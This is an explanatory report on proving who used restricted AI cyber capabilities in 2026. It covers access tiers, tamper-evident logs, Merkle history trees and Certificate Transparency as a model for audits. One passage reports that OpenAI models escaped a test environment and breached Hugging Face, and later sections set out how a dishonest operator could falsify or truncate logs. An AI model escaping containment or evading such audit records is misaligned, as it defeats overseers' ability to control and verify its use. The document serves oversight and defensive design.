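# Proving when dangerous AI capabilities were used, and by whom

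## What has to be proved, and to whom

Some AI models can find flaws in software and write programs that exploit them. During 2026 the companies with the strongest such models, joined later by the US government, began to choose who may use that ability. The public gets versions that block most of this work, and approved users get versions that block less. A company that promises to limit the less restricted versions to approved users is usually the only party that can see who used them, so outsiders have little evidence beyond the company's word that it kept the promise.

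A restricted capability is an ability of an AI model that only approved people may use, under stated conditions. The operator is the organization that runs the model and usually keeps the log of its use. A call is one request to the model and the model's answer.

### Who could use what in 2026

In April Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, and kept it off general sale. Access went through a programme named Project Glasswing, which started with about 50 organizations and added about 150 more over the summer, according to Tolomia's *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (2026). Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), and Anthropic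 found 5,500 more by scanning open-source code itself. More than 33,000 of these rank as critical or high severity so far, and an attacker could use the same list.

On 2 June the government issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", with the help of a classified test of cyber skill. Developers may give the government such a model up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it, and may choose those partners together with the government. All of this is formally voluntary, as section 3(c) disclaims any mandatory licence.

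In practice, the government soon went further than the text. Within two weeks the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version that Anthropic had pitched as safer, and Anthropic took both offline. On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers, all approved by the administration, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI complied but objected in the same statement that such a process should not "become the long-term default". The export controls on both Anthropic models ended four days later, though the Commerce Department kept the power to revoke access, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

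Accounts conflict over who now decides which users get access to frontier AI models. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of a July report by CNBC, cites anonymous sources who expected every future partner to need explicit government approval through a new clearinghouse named Gold Eagle. But a White House official told CNBC that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". The written rules might settle the matter, but the administration finalized them in August and had not released them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A coalition from left and right asked for the rules to be published, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that the companies that had read them were the big ones.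 Trusted-partner status may be one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*.

In September OpenAI rated its next model, Astra, as the first to reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber risk. It planned to release Astra broadly but limit the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Fried, 2026). A specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber, followed on 5 November. OpenAI has two tiers of approved security users, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for simulated attacks. At first, only selected Red customers got GPT-6 Cyber. Researchers had used it to write working exploits for 948 Linux kernel flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid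 growing alarm* (Shao, 2026). Google runs a similar programme, Fairwind, which gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the cyber guardrails.

Anthropic merged its programmes into three tiers in October. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced access to Mythos for any qualifying security team. The Defense tier covers work such as malware analysis, and individual researchers and bug hunters can apply, according to Anthropic's help page. The Red Team tier adds authorized break-in tests and takes only organizations. The Specialized tier has the fewest restrictions, and Anthropic and the US government jointly vet each member. Since 30 November, verified US public-sector teams can also apply to use Mythos 5.2 inside Amazon's government cloud, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

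The White House now helps choose the users. Officials are involved in deciding who gets the top tier and early access to new models, and they have shown that they can shut a model off temporarily. Reuters reported no such joint vetting for the larger lower tiers. Meanwhile, the list of approved users has grown from about 50 organizations to an open-ended one that includes freelancers, which makes a promise about who has access harder to check.

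### The claim, in four parts

The promise is that every call to the restricted capability had a valid authorization record when it was made. An authorization record is a signed statement of who may use the capability, for what purpose, and until when.

For example, a company runs a model that finds exploits and lets one named customer use it for 30 days to test a listed set of the customer's own systems. Two of the company's officers must approve this use, and both sign the authorization record. No one else is authorized to use the model during that period. After day 30, an outside auditor arrives and must confirm that nobody else used it.

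Write C for the set of calls that actually happened in those 30 days. The claim holds if, for every call c in C, there is an authorization record a such that:

- a names the user who made c,
- c falls within the purpose stated in a,
- the time of c lies between the start and end dates of a,
- both officers signed a before c took place, and nobody had revoked it by then.

The last condition matters because in June 2026 a foreign user of Mythos 5 could be within the rules one day and outside them the next. An auditor therefore needs to know what the rules and records were at the moment of each call, not what they are on the day of the audit.

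The auditor sees authorization records and a log, L, that the operator hands over, but she never sees C. To get from this evidence to the claim, she needs four separate things to be true.

1. Nobody altered the record. The entries and the authorizations read today as they did when someone first wrote them. Otherwise an operator who finds an unapproved call in week two could delete the entry, or write an approval afterwards and date it to week one.
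2. The record is complete. Every call that happened is in the log, or in symbols, C is a subset of L.
3. The named person really made the call. A log holds an account name or a key, and people share keys, lose them and have them stolen.
4. The call followed the rule. User, purpose, dates and approvals all match.

These can fail independently. An unaltered log may be missing some calls, and a complete log may include many that an intruder made with a stolen password.

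The second part is the hard one, because showing that "nobody else used it" means proving that something didn't happen. A log with ten thousand authorized entries could still be missing one call that bypassed it. That call doesn't have to come from a thief. According to a headline in TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, OpenAI's own models escaped a test environment in the summer of 2026 and breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Fried reported that OpenAI had taken its production safeguards down for the test. A list of customer calls, even an accurate one, would not have included that episode. To check that a record is complete, an auditor has to ask about research runs, internal tests and spare copies of the model as well as paying users.

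For the third part, current practice is improving. According to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum, members of the Defense tier have until 15 December 2026 to adopt phishing-resistant login methods and stop using API keys. An API key is a string that a program sends with each request, and anyone who copies it can make calls in its owner's name. Resale makes this part harder to prove. TechRadar noted that OpenAI lets approved security firms build its cyber models into products for their own clients, and in August Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* promised something similar for partners' tools. The operator's log may then show the security firm, even though the person who typed the request works somewhere else.

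All four parts also depend on what counts as a call to the restricted capability. Fable and Mythos "are the same underlying model", according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but Fable has extra safeguards and anyone can use it. One definition counts only calls to Mythos, the version with reduced safeguards. This is easy to check because it depends only on which version received the request. Another definition counts every call that produced an exploit, including calls by Fable users who got around the safeguards. This is much closer to what people worry about, but it requires someone to read and judge an enormous number of ordinary conversations. Most verification tools fit the first definition, and a sound proof based on that definition can still miss exploits that users obtained through Fable.

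### Who wants the proof

The auditor in the example has to satisfy somebody, and the candidates distrust different people.

A regulator distrusts the operator, but it can usually demand the raw log and keep it secret, so it has the least need for clever cryptography. But a legal demand can't produce an entry the operator never wrote. A rule like the June ban on foreign nationals also makes the third part especially important to the regulator, because it has to learn who was at the keyboard and that person's nationality.

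Customers also distrust the operator and each other. A customer wants assurance that nobody else acted under its authorization, but it wants the auditor to see as little as possible while confirming this, because the log of its calls comes close to listing its unrepaired weaknesses. These two wishes conflict, and the conflict is harder to resolve because the customer cannot opt out of logging, since Anthropic makes data retention a condition of entry.

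Members of the public have reason to distrust both the operator and the government that approves the users. In a June statement carried by AsiaOne, Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan complained that the administration was deciding company by company: "No law. No process. No oversight." Even a flawless proof that every user was on the approved list gives limited assurance to people who may not learn how names get onto it.

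Rival governments also need proof. A rival state would like to know that a model licensed for defence is not secretly mapping its power grid, but it will not trust the operator, the US government, or an auditor chosen by either. It has no court to go to, and nobody will show it the log. Allies have some of the same problem. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK's AI Security Institute until US officials had tested them, and Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An Emirati official, Omran Sharaf, told Axios that partners should apply similar standards together "rather than having something that gets imposed". Such standards would need a shared method of verification.

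The company's own board may also want proof. Directors are accountable for whether the company keeps its promise, but they can't check this themselves and depend for information on the executives and engineers who could break it. The worst version of this problem is misuse by the leaders of a company or a state, who may control both the approvals and the keys.

Handing the log to an inspector may satisfy a regulator, but it won't convince a rival state. A scheme that a rival state would accept has to work even when that state distrusts the operator, its government and the auditor. Such a scheme is much harder to build, and a board probably doesn't need it. Anyone who proposes a verification scheme should therefore have to say whom it is meant to convince.

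### What a proof leaves open

Checking that a limit held is different from enforcing it. Prevention acts before the answer reaches the user, through identity checks, classifiers (programs that screen requests and block the dangerous ones), or training like the kind OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes, which is meant to keep the model within the scope that researchers set. Prevention can also block legitimate work. Fried reported that OpenAI had warned that Astra's safeguards may flag such work and, for customers who connect by API, stop the task.

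Detection happens only after somebody has the exploit. It can deter people who expect to get caught, and it shows which systems need repair first. How useful this is depends on how quickly it happens. According to Anthropic, one analyst at the contractor Booz Allen used Mythos Preview to review eight production systems, spread over 138 code repositories, in twelve days. In the running example, an intruder with the same tool and the same diligence could do that twice before the 30 days ended, and an auditor who came on day 40 could only record what had already happened.

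Proof that a use was authorized doesn't show that approving it was a good idea. Members of Anthropic's Specialized tier may test power grids, flight systems and the infrastructure for transfers between banks. An authorization for such work can have two valid signatures and the right dates and still be foolish. The user's purpose is also hard to verify. The same call can serve a repair or an attack, as Anthropic concedes when it describes cybersecurity as "inherently dual use", so no log entry can settle what the user meant to do. The practical remedy is to write purposes that an outsider can check, such as a list of systems the user may probe, so that an auditor can compare the targets with the list. Judging intent remains the responsibility of the officers who signed.

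The proof also concerns a single operator. When a developer releases a model for anyone to download and run, no single operator controls its use or keeps a log that can be audited. This kind of verification is therefore worth doing as long as the best models stay on servers that somebody controls. ChinaTechNews reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6 in July.

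### The building blocks

Six tools recur in nearly every proposal. Each has a narrow purpose, and much of the confusion in this field comes from using one where another is needed.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same data always gives the same string, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. There is no publicly known practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash; brute force would take about 2^128 attempts. If the auditor received the hash of the log on day 10, then on day 40 she can recompute it from the first ten days of entries and check whether anyone has changed them, though she cannot recover the original entries from the hash.

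A digital signature uses a pair of matching keys. The signer keeps the private key and publishes the other. Anyone with the public key can check that the private key produced the signature on a document, and nobody without the private key can forge one. In the example, the two officers sign the authorization record this way. But the signature only shows which key was used, so a thief with an officer's key can produce equally valid signatures. It also doesn't prove when the record was signed, because the signer can enter any date. To rule out backdating, somebody else must have seen the signed record, or its hash, before the call.

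A commitment is a short string that fixes a piece of data while keeping it hidden. The owner can later reveal the data, and others can check it against the string. To commit to a message m, the owner can pick a long random number r and publish c = H(r, m), where H is a hash function. To open the commitment, the owner reveals r and m, and anyone can recompute c. The random number is needed to stop outsiders from finding m by guessing. If the operator published a plain hash of its customer's name, and there were only 200 possible customers, an outsider could hash all 200 names and look for the match.

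A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. For example, suppose Alice wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls differ in colour. He hides them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, Alice can always answer correctly. If they are the same, she has to guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. Her friend ends up convinced without learning which ball is which colour. Modern proofs do the same for statements about computer records, usually in a single message. The operator could seal every log entry and the list of approved users in cryptographic commitments, then prove that each entry names somebody on the list without showing the auditor any names. The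 proof covers only the sealed entries, so it would not detect a call that was never logged.

Secret sharing splits a key among several parties so that none of them can use it alone. Suppose the key is a number S, to be shared between two officers. A random number b defines the straight line f(x) = S + bx, and the first officer receives f(1) and the second f(2). Two points determine a line, so together the officers can compute S = 2f(1) − f(2). If the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number, one point alone fits every possible value of S, so neither officer can learn anything about the key from a single share. A third share, f(3), would let any two of three people recover the key, and curves of higher degree allow larger quorums. Parties who each hold a share of a key and must cooperate to use it are called trustees. Splitting the key is stronger than requiring two signatures, because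 an engineer can rewrite the software that checks signatures, whereas a model locked with a shared key stays locked until both officers act. Once they have combined their shares, however, whoever holds the assembled key can keep it.

Attestation is a statement signed by hardware about which software it is running. The manufacturer builds a private key into the chip. When a program starts, the chip computes the program's hash and signs it, and a remote auditor compares that hash with the hash of code she has inspected. (OpenAI also lists "legal attestations" among its access controls, as quoted by TechRadar, but those are presumably promises signed by customers and unrelated to chips.) In the example, the auditor could use attestation to confirm that the server ran the version of the software that logs every call. She has to trust the manufacturer and trust that nobody has extracted the key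 from the chip. The signature also covers only that one machine. If an employee copies the model to another computer, the first chip's attestations will still be accurate, but they won't show what the other computer is running.

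## Logs that show when they have been altered

An auditor has little reason to believe that an ordinary log file is unaltered, because anyone with administrator rights on the operator's server can delete a line without leaving a trace in the file. A tamper-evident log lets outsiders detect later changes and deletions, though not prevent them. The simplest design, the hash chain, is enough if the auditor regularly collects a hash and is willing to read every entry. Forward-secure logs add protection against intruders, and history trees let the auditor check an untrusted operator with little computation.

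### Hash chains

In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the one before. Write X₁, X₂ and so on for the contents of the entries, and H for the hash function. After each entry the logging program computes

Cᵢ = H(Cᵢ₋₁ ‖ Xᵢ)

where ‖ means joining two strings end to end and C₀ is a fixed starting value. The result is a single 32-byte string that depends on every entry so far and on their order. An auditor who collected C₃₂₀₀ on day 10 can therefore detect a later change to any of the first 3,200 entries.

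This works only because she has her own copy of the hash. The formula contains no secret, so an operator who alters an entry can recompute all the later hashes and leave a chain that looks intact. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested a chain in a prototype log for AI agents, which are programs that let a model carry out long tasks by running commands and using other software. They edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. By checking the links between entries, they detected the changes at nine positions but missed those to the last entry, because no later entry contained its hash. The simulated attacker left the later hashes unchanged. An attacker who recomputed them would have escaped detection at all ten positions unless the checker held an outside copy.

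Checking a hash chain also takes a lot of computation and data. To confirm that one old entry belongs under the latest hash, an auditor has to work through every entry after it. Crosby and Wallach (2009) pointed out in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that in a log of 80 million entries, this means about 40 million hashes on average, or 800 MB. A customer checking just one of its own calls would need all that data too.

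### Forward-secure logs

A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag that a program computes from a message and a secret key. Nobody can produce a valid tag without the key. If the server tags every log entry, an intruder needs the key to rewrite entries undetected, but the key is on the same server. According to Ma and Tsudik's *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, Bellare and Yee proposed replacing the key at the end of each time period and were the first to define the property this gives a log.

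Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, went further in the late 1990s by replacing the key after every entry and adding a hash chain. The logging machine shares a first key, A₀, with a trusted machine somewhere else. For entry number i it then does four things:

1. It encrypts the contents with a key derived from Aᵢ and from the type of entry.
2. It extends the hash chain to cover the encrypted contents, giving Yᵢ.
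3. It computes the tag Zᵢ = MAC(Aᵢ, Yᵢ).
4. It computes the next key, Aᵢ₊₁ = H(Aᵢ), and erases Aᵢ.

An intruder who takes over after entry 5,000 finds A₅₀₀₁ in memory but can't work out A₅₀₀₀ or any earlier key, because nobody can run a hash function backwards. The intruder can delete old entries but can't write replacements with valid tags. The trusted machine can compute every key in turn from A₀ and check every tag. It can also give an auditor the decryption keys for some types of entry and withhold the rest, which suits customers who don't want their weaknesses shared.

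The design has two gaps. Entries written after a break-in are worthless as evidence, because the intruder controls what the machine logs. The intruder can also cut off the end of the log, including the entries from just before the break-in, which are the most likely to describe it. Ma and Tsudik showed that the trusted machine can't detect that these entries are missing unless it already has a record of how many there should be. Schneier and Kelsey have the machine write a closing record and erase the last key when it finishes a file, after which nobody can shorten the file unnoticed. This doesn't protect a log in constant use, because the file stays open.

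Ma and Tsudik addressed this by combining all the tags into one running tag and discarding the individual ones. An intruder who never saw the separate tags can't remove the last few from the combined tag, so a shortened log no longer matches it. They also offered a version with public-key signatures, which is useful when the operator distrusts the auditor as well, since anyone who can check an ordinary MAC can also forge one.

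*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, a system of this kind for Linux servers. Nitro records system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. It could therefore show that some program had opened the file containing the model, which a list of customer requests would not show. Many older tools put each event in a queue and process it a moment later, so a fast intruder can take control and alter the queue first. Nitro signs each event immediately, inside the core of the operating system, and then changes the key. It also periodically stores an encrypted copy of the running tag, so that an auditor who finds tampering can tell which earlier entries are still intact.

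Overload was a bigger practical problem than forgery. In seven stress tests, QuickLog2, the best earlier tamper-evident system, lost 31% to 98% of its log data, while Nitro lost 0 to 2.2% and ran 10 to 25 times faster. When Zhao and colleagues added the same cryptography to a fast existing logger without redesigning it, it lost 10% to 52%, so operators should be wary of adding signatures to their current logging. Losing 2% would still be serious in a log meant to contain every call, though requests to an AI model arrive far more slowly than system calls in a stress test. A ready-made forward-secure module is available for the common logging program syslog-ng, according to its *secure-logging* manual page.

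All of these designs assume that the machine erases its old keys. That is reasonable when an honest operator fears a later break-in, but a dishonest operator can copy A₀ on the first day and rewrite the whole log later. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* describes an insider who watches the log grow and then tries to rewind the machine to an earlier state. Existing schemes fail against this insider, even with a small amount of protected memory. The paper proposes using a pair of keys that change at different rates, which still requires that protected memory.

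### Merkle history trees

Crosby and Wallach assumed that a log's operator might be dishonest, so their design doesn't rely on the operator to erase anything. Auditors collect hashes of the log as it grows, and the operator has to answer their challenges with proofs. A Merkle tree makes this practical. To build one, a program hashes the log entries, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats until only one hash is left.

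Take a log with eight entries, X₁ to X₈. The operator first hashes each entry, giving h₁ to h₈, then builds the tree:

- P₁ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), P₂ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄), P₃ = H(h₅ ‖ h₆), P₄ = H(h₇ ‖ h₈)
- Q₁ = H(P₁ ‖ P₂), Q₂ = H(P₃ ‖ P₄)
- R₈ = H(Q₁ ‖ Q₂)

R₈ is the root. It took 15 hashes to build, and a change to any entry changes it. Real systems put a 0 in front of an entry and a 1 in front of a pair of hashes before hashing, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry. The operator signs the root and gives it to the auditor.

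Now suppose she wants proof that entry 6 is in the log. The operator sends her the entry and three hashes: h₅, P₄ and Q₁. She hashes the entry to get h₆, and then computes

- P₃ = H(h₅ ‖ h₆)
- Q₂ = H(P₃ ‖ P₄)
- R₈ = H(Q₁ ‖ Q₂)

If the last value matches the root she already holds, entry 6 is in the log at that position. This is called an inclusion proof, and the only information it gives her about the other seven entries is three hashes.

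She also needs to know that the log has only grown. Suppose she collected a root when there were six entries. At that time the tree had a full left half and one pair on the right, so its root was R₆ = H(Q₁ ‖ P₃). To prove that the log of eight extends the log of six, the operator sends Q₁, P₃ and P₄, and she makes two checks:

- H(Q₁ ‖ P₃) must equal the old root, R₆.
- H(Q₁ ‖ H(P₃ ‖ P₄)) must equal the new root, R₈.

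This is a consistency proof. If the operator had altered entry 2 in the meantime, the new tree would have a different Q₁. The old Q₁ would pass only the first check, and the new Q₁ would pass only the second. The operator has to use the same Q₁ in both, so one check would fail. The standards body IETF defines both kinds of proof in RFC 9162, and the example follows its layout. Crosby and Wallach fill the empty places in an unfinished tree with a blank marker, which changes the values but not the reasoning.

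Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. A log with 2²⁰ entries, just over a million, needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. A log with a billion entries needs 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. Crosby and Wallach's prototype returned about 3 KB for a random entry in their log of 80 million, while the hash chain needed 800 MB. Their proofs are larger than the minimum partly because every hash carries 20 bytes of search labels.

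The prototype added 1,750 entries a second on one core of a 2009 processor, signing the root each time. Signing took 83% of the work, and without it the rate rose to 10,500 entries a second. The prototype could produce 8,600 proofs a second for recent entries, but only 32 a second for entries scattered through the whole log, because the computer had to fetch old data from disk. The tree roughly doubled the storage, adding 13.6 GB to a 14 GB log. Operators can use an existing program, Trillian, to keep a log in this form, as transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains.

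The search labels allow an auditor to ask for every entry of a given kind and check that the operator left none out. Suppose the operator flags each call made under one customer's authorization. Each hash in the tree is then flagged if either of the two hashes below it is. To answer the query, the operator sends all the entries under flagged branches and a single hash for each unflagged branch. The auditor checks that none of those single hashes carries the flag. The same method lets an operator delete old entries and prove that it deleted only those that an agreed rule allowed, which could help an operator that has promised to delete customers' prompts after a fixed period. In one test, Crosby and Wallach removed 98% of the entries and were left with a tree 2.3% of the original size. But these proofs are reliable only if the flags are correct. Crosby and Wallach trusted whoever submitted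 an entry to label it correctly, and an AI operator that writes its own entries could leave the flag off a call it wanted to hide.

The tree also reveals tampering only if someone checks its roots. An operator who knows that nobody will ever check a particular root can change the entries under it without being detected. Crosby and Wallach therefore require those who submit entries to pass each root to auditors immediately, and at least one auditor must be honest.

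### What to record about a call

Each entry has to give the auditor enough to check the claim for one call, preferably without showing her the customer's secrets.

| Field | What the auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| Commitments to the prompt and the answer | Whether a text that someone produces later is the original |
| Model version | Whether the call went to the restricted version |
| User, with the user's own signature | Whose key made the request |
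| Authorization record, by its position in the log | Whether both officers had signed before the call |
| Hash of the access rules in force | Which rules applied at that moment |
| Time | Whether the call fell within the approved dates |

The prompt and answer need commitments rather than plain hashes, because an outsider could guess a short prompt.

Keeping authorization records in the same log as the calls helps show whether approval came first. If a call is entry 900, an operator who forgot to get approval can't later insert one at entry 412. But the operator could still run the call, get approval afterwards, and only then log both, with the approval first. The recorded times can also be false, because the operator's clock can show anything. Regular roots narrow down when each entry was added. If an entry appears under the three o'clock root but not the two o'clock one, the operator added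 it during that hour, whatever time it carries.

Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, built a prototype that decides whether to allow a request by reading rules from a policy file, and includes a hash of that file in the record. This would have been useful in June 2026, when the rules on foreign users changed within days. The prototype protects the model name, user name and time supplied by the calling software from later changes, but it doesn't check that they are correct, which is why the table includes a signature from the user.

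Logs of agents need more detail, because one approved request may lead to hundreds of commands. Bindschaedler and colleagues record eight things for each action: what the model proposed, which automatic checks it passed, who approved it, what ran, what changed, which documents and environment the agent used, which versions of the code were running, and who delegated the task. For a break-in test, the command that ran is probably the most useful, since an auditor can compare its target with the list of systems the customer approved. The delegation field could help with resale, because it points to an entry in the log of whoever passed on the request. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's reasoning because it varies between model versions and raises privacy and property questions, and because the provider's contract may forbid customers to log it.

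Fixed fields also make the log easier to search. In a simulated incident, a text search for the automatic checks returned 79 matches, one of them relevant, while a search by field returned only the relevant entry. The comparison was with plain text logging, though, and the researchers wrote the incident and the questions themselves.

### When to write the entry

The operator has to write the log entry before it releases the answer. If the answer goes out first, a crash or power cut just afterward can destroy the only record of it, leaving somebody with an exploit that the log doesn't mention. An operator could also cause such a crash on purpose. Beshane points out that a system logically can't both guarantee that the record survives a crash and reply before it has saved anything. An earlier version of Beshane's system was supposed to log in the background, but its released code did not reproduce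 the performance reported in the first paper.

The rebuilt version returns a signed receipt with each decision. The receipt contains the request's identifier, a commitment to its contents, its number in the log, and a marker that shows whether the record had reached the disk. If an operator chooses to write only to the computer's memory, the marker shows that the record may not survive. If a write fails, the program stops accepting requests, because continuing would leave a gap in the numbering. After a restart, it will not open a log with missing numbers.

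Beshane measured the cost on an Apple M4 Pro with four requests running at once:

| What happens before the reply | Median delay | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check only | 0.001 ms | 1,717,597 |
| Signed record in memory | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| Signed record confirmed on disk | 16 ms | about 242 |

The 16 milliseconds hardly matter when a model takes several seconds to answer. The limit of about 240 requests a second matters more. Sending more requests in parallel didn't raise it, because requests have to be numbered one at a time. That still allows about 21 million calls a day, which looks sufficient for a restricted tier with vetted customers. The test used one simple policy on one computer, with no network and no real model.

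The log for agents also takes little time and storage. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, recording an action took a median of 0.048 milliseconds and used 512 bytes, compared with 272 bytes for a plain log. One action in a hundred took about 30 milliseconds, because the program then sealed a batch of 100 entries under a Merkle root and prepared it for publication. Most of the actions were synthetic, but the researchers saw the same pattern when they replayed 38 real ones from a coding agent.

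Neither prototype deals with answers that appear on the screen while the model is still writing them. To follow the rule strictly, an operator would have to hold back the answer until it was complete, or log it in pieces. It could also write one entry when the request arrives and another before it sends the answer, so that an interrupted call would appear as a request with no answer.

### What a dishonest operator can still do

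Cheating doesn't require breaking the cryptography. The two 2026 prototypes rely on SHA-256 and on the signature schemes Ed25519 and ECDSA. Neither paper reports a new attack on any of these, but neither was meant to find one. Crosby and Wallach's prototype used SHA-1, for which researchers published a collision in 2017. An operator that keeps logs for many years should expect to rehash old logs with a newer function, and must do so while people still trust the original function.

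An operator that holds all the keys can write a false log from the beginning, in which every hash matches and every signature is valid. At the speed Beshane measured for records in memory, a false log of a million calls would take about 37 seconds. If the auditor first sees a root on day 40, she cannot distinguish this log from a real one. She needs to have collected roots throughout the 30 days.

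The operator can also delete everything after the last root that an outsider saw and write a new ending. Beshane's program would accept such a log, because an older copy of the whole directory still passes its checks. How much the operator can rewrite depends on how often it publishes a root. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish theirs on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. If there is one action a second and the operator publishes a root on time after every 100 actions, it can rewrite at most about the last 100 seconds. They estimate that publishing at this rate would cost $2.30 per 100,000 actions on a cheap secondary network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. If the roots were not published in a public place, the operator could also keep two logs and show different ones to different auditors.

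Finally, the operator can leave a call out of the log. Hashes can't reveal this because they cover only entries that were written, and Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. A customer who kept a signed receipt can demand the matching entry and an inclusion proof, so the operator can't quietly drop that customer's calls. But an insider who makes unapproved calls has no reason to ask for a receipt.

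## Opening the log to outside witnesses

Publishing a log makes it much harder for the operator to rewrite, because the operator can't change copies that other people already hold. The largest working example is Certificate Transparency, the public record of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

### From submission to inspection

When someone opens a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to that web address. Certificate authorities sign these statements, and a browser accepts a certificate from any authority on its built-in list, so one careless or hacked authority can vouch for an impostor of any site. In 2011 intruders broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. Google engineers began work on Certificate Transparency in response, and the IETF published the design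 in 2013. An authority can still issue a bad certificate under this system, but the certificate becomes public, so others can spot it and object.

It works in six steps:

1. The authority sends a draft of the certificate to several logs. The draft contains a deliberate defect that makes browsers reject it.
2. Each log's server returns a signed promise to add the certificate within a set time, conventionally 24 hours.
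3. The authority puts the promises into the final certificate and gives it to the website.
4. The visitor's browser looks for promises from at least two logs and refuses the certificate if they are missing.
5. Monitors download the logs and search for web addresses they care about.
6. Auditors check that each log only grows and that its entries match its signed roots. In practice monitors often do this too.

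Transparency.dev's *Certificate Transparency* explains why the draft is needed. The final certificate has to contain the log's promise, but the log needs something to record before it can issue that promise.

Authorities comply because of step 4. Customers don't want certificates that browsers reject, so an authority has to use the logs to sell its certificates.

Certificate Transparency logs took in 10.94 billion certificates in the first quarter of 2026, according to Cloudflare Radar figures in TechnologyChecker's *SSL Certificate Statistics Q3 2026*. That probably includes many repeats, since each certificate goes to more than one log. One log, run by the certificate authority Let's Encrypt, held 88 million entries and was growing by about 58,000 an hour, according to Cloudflare Radar's *Certificate Transparency for Let's Encrypt 'Willow2027h1'*. That is 1.4 million entries a day, probably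 more than a restricted AI model with vetted users would need.

### A bad certificate and a broken log

The internet company Cloudflare runs 1.1.1.1, a public service that looks up the numeric addresses of websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority, Fina, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Fina said it had made them for internal tests and had entered the wrong addresses. An attacker who had the matching private keys and could intercept traffic from devices that trusted Fina could have impersonated the service to those devices. Microsoft's software trusted Fina by default, but Chrome, Apple and Mozilla did not. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had used the certificates to impersonate the service. Fina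 also said it had destroyed the private keys, but Cloudflare could not check this.

All twelve certificates were in the public logs, but more than 18 months passed before somebody posted about them on the forum Hacker News. Cloudflare sells monitoring of these logs to its customers, yet it missed all twelve. Its system ignored certificates for numeric addresses and produced too many alerts for staff to review by hand. Because of the noise, Cloudflare had never switched on alerts for all its own domains. It then misjudged two reports from outsiders before acting on a third.

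Even the logging was partly luck. Browsers require certificates to be logged, but most of the programs that use 1.1.1.1 don't, so Fina could have left these ones out and they would have worked just as well with those programs.

Logs can also fail. On 30 June 2021, a monitor named Cert Spotter downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries of a log named Yeti 2022 and computed a root that differed from the one the log had signed. Ayer (2021), in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, traced the difference to one wrong bit in one entry's hash, probably from a hardware fault or a cosmic ray. The operator couldn't repair the log, because a corrected root would have contradicted the signed one, and finding a certificate to match the wrong hash would have required breaking SHA-256. The operator stopped accepting entries, and browsers moved to drop the log. Web users noticed nothing,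 because their certificates also carried promises from other logs. In July 2025, Chrome retired another log from the same series, Yeti 2025, after errors that Ibarra Lopez (2025), in *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*, described as unrecoverable.

In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. Only one came from a security compromise. In six cases, a log issued a promise to include a certificate and then failed to include it, so Ayer recommends that logs store the new signed root before they return any promise. Aas (2025) reports in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* that Let's Encrypt's newer logs already hold each submission until it is in the tree.

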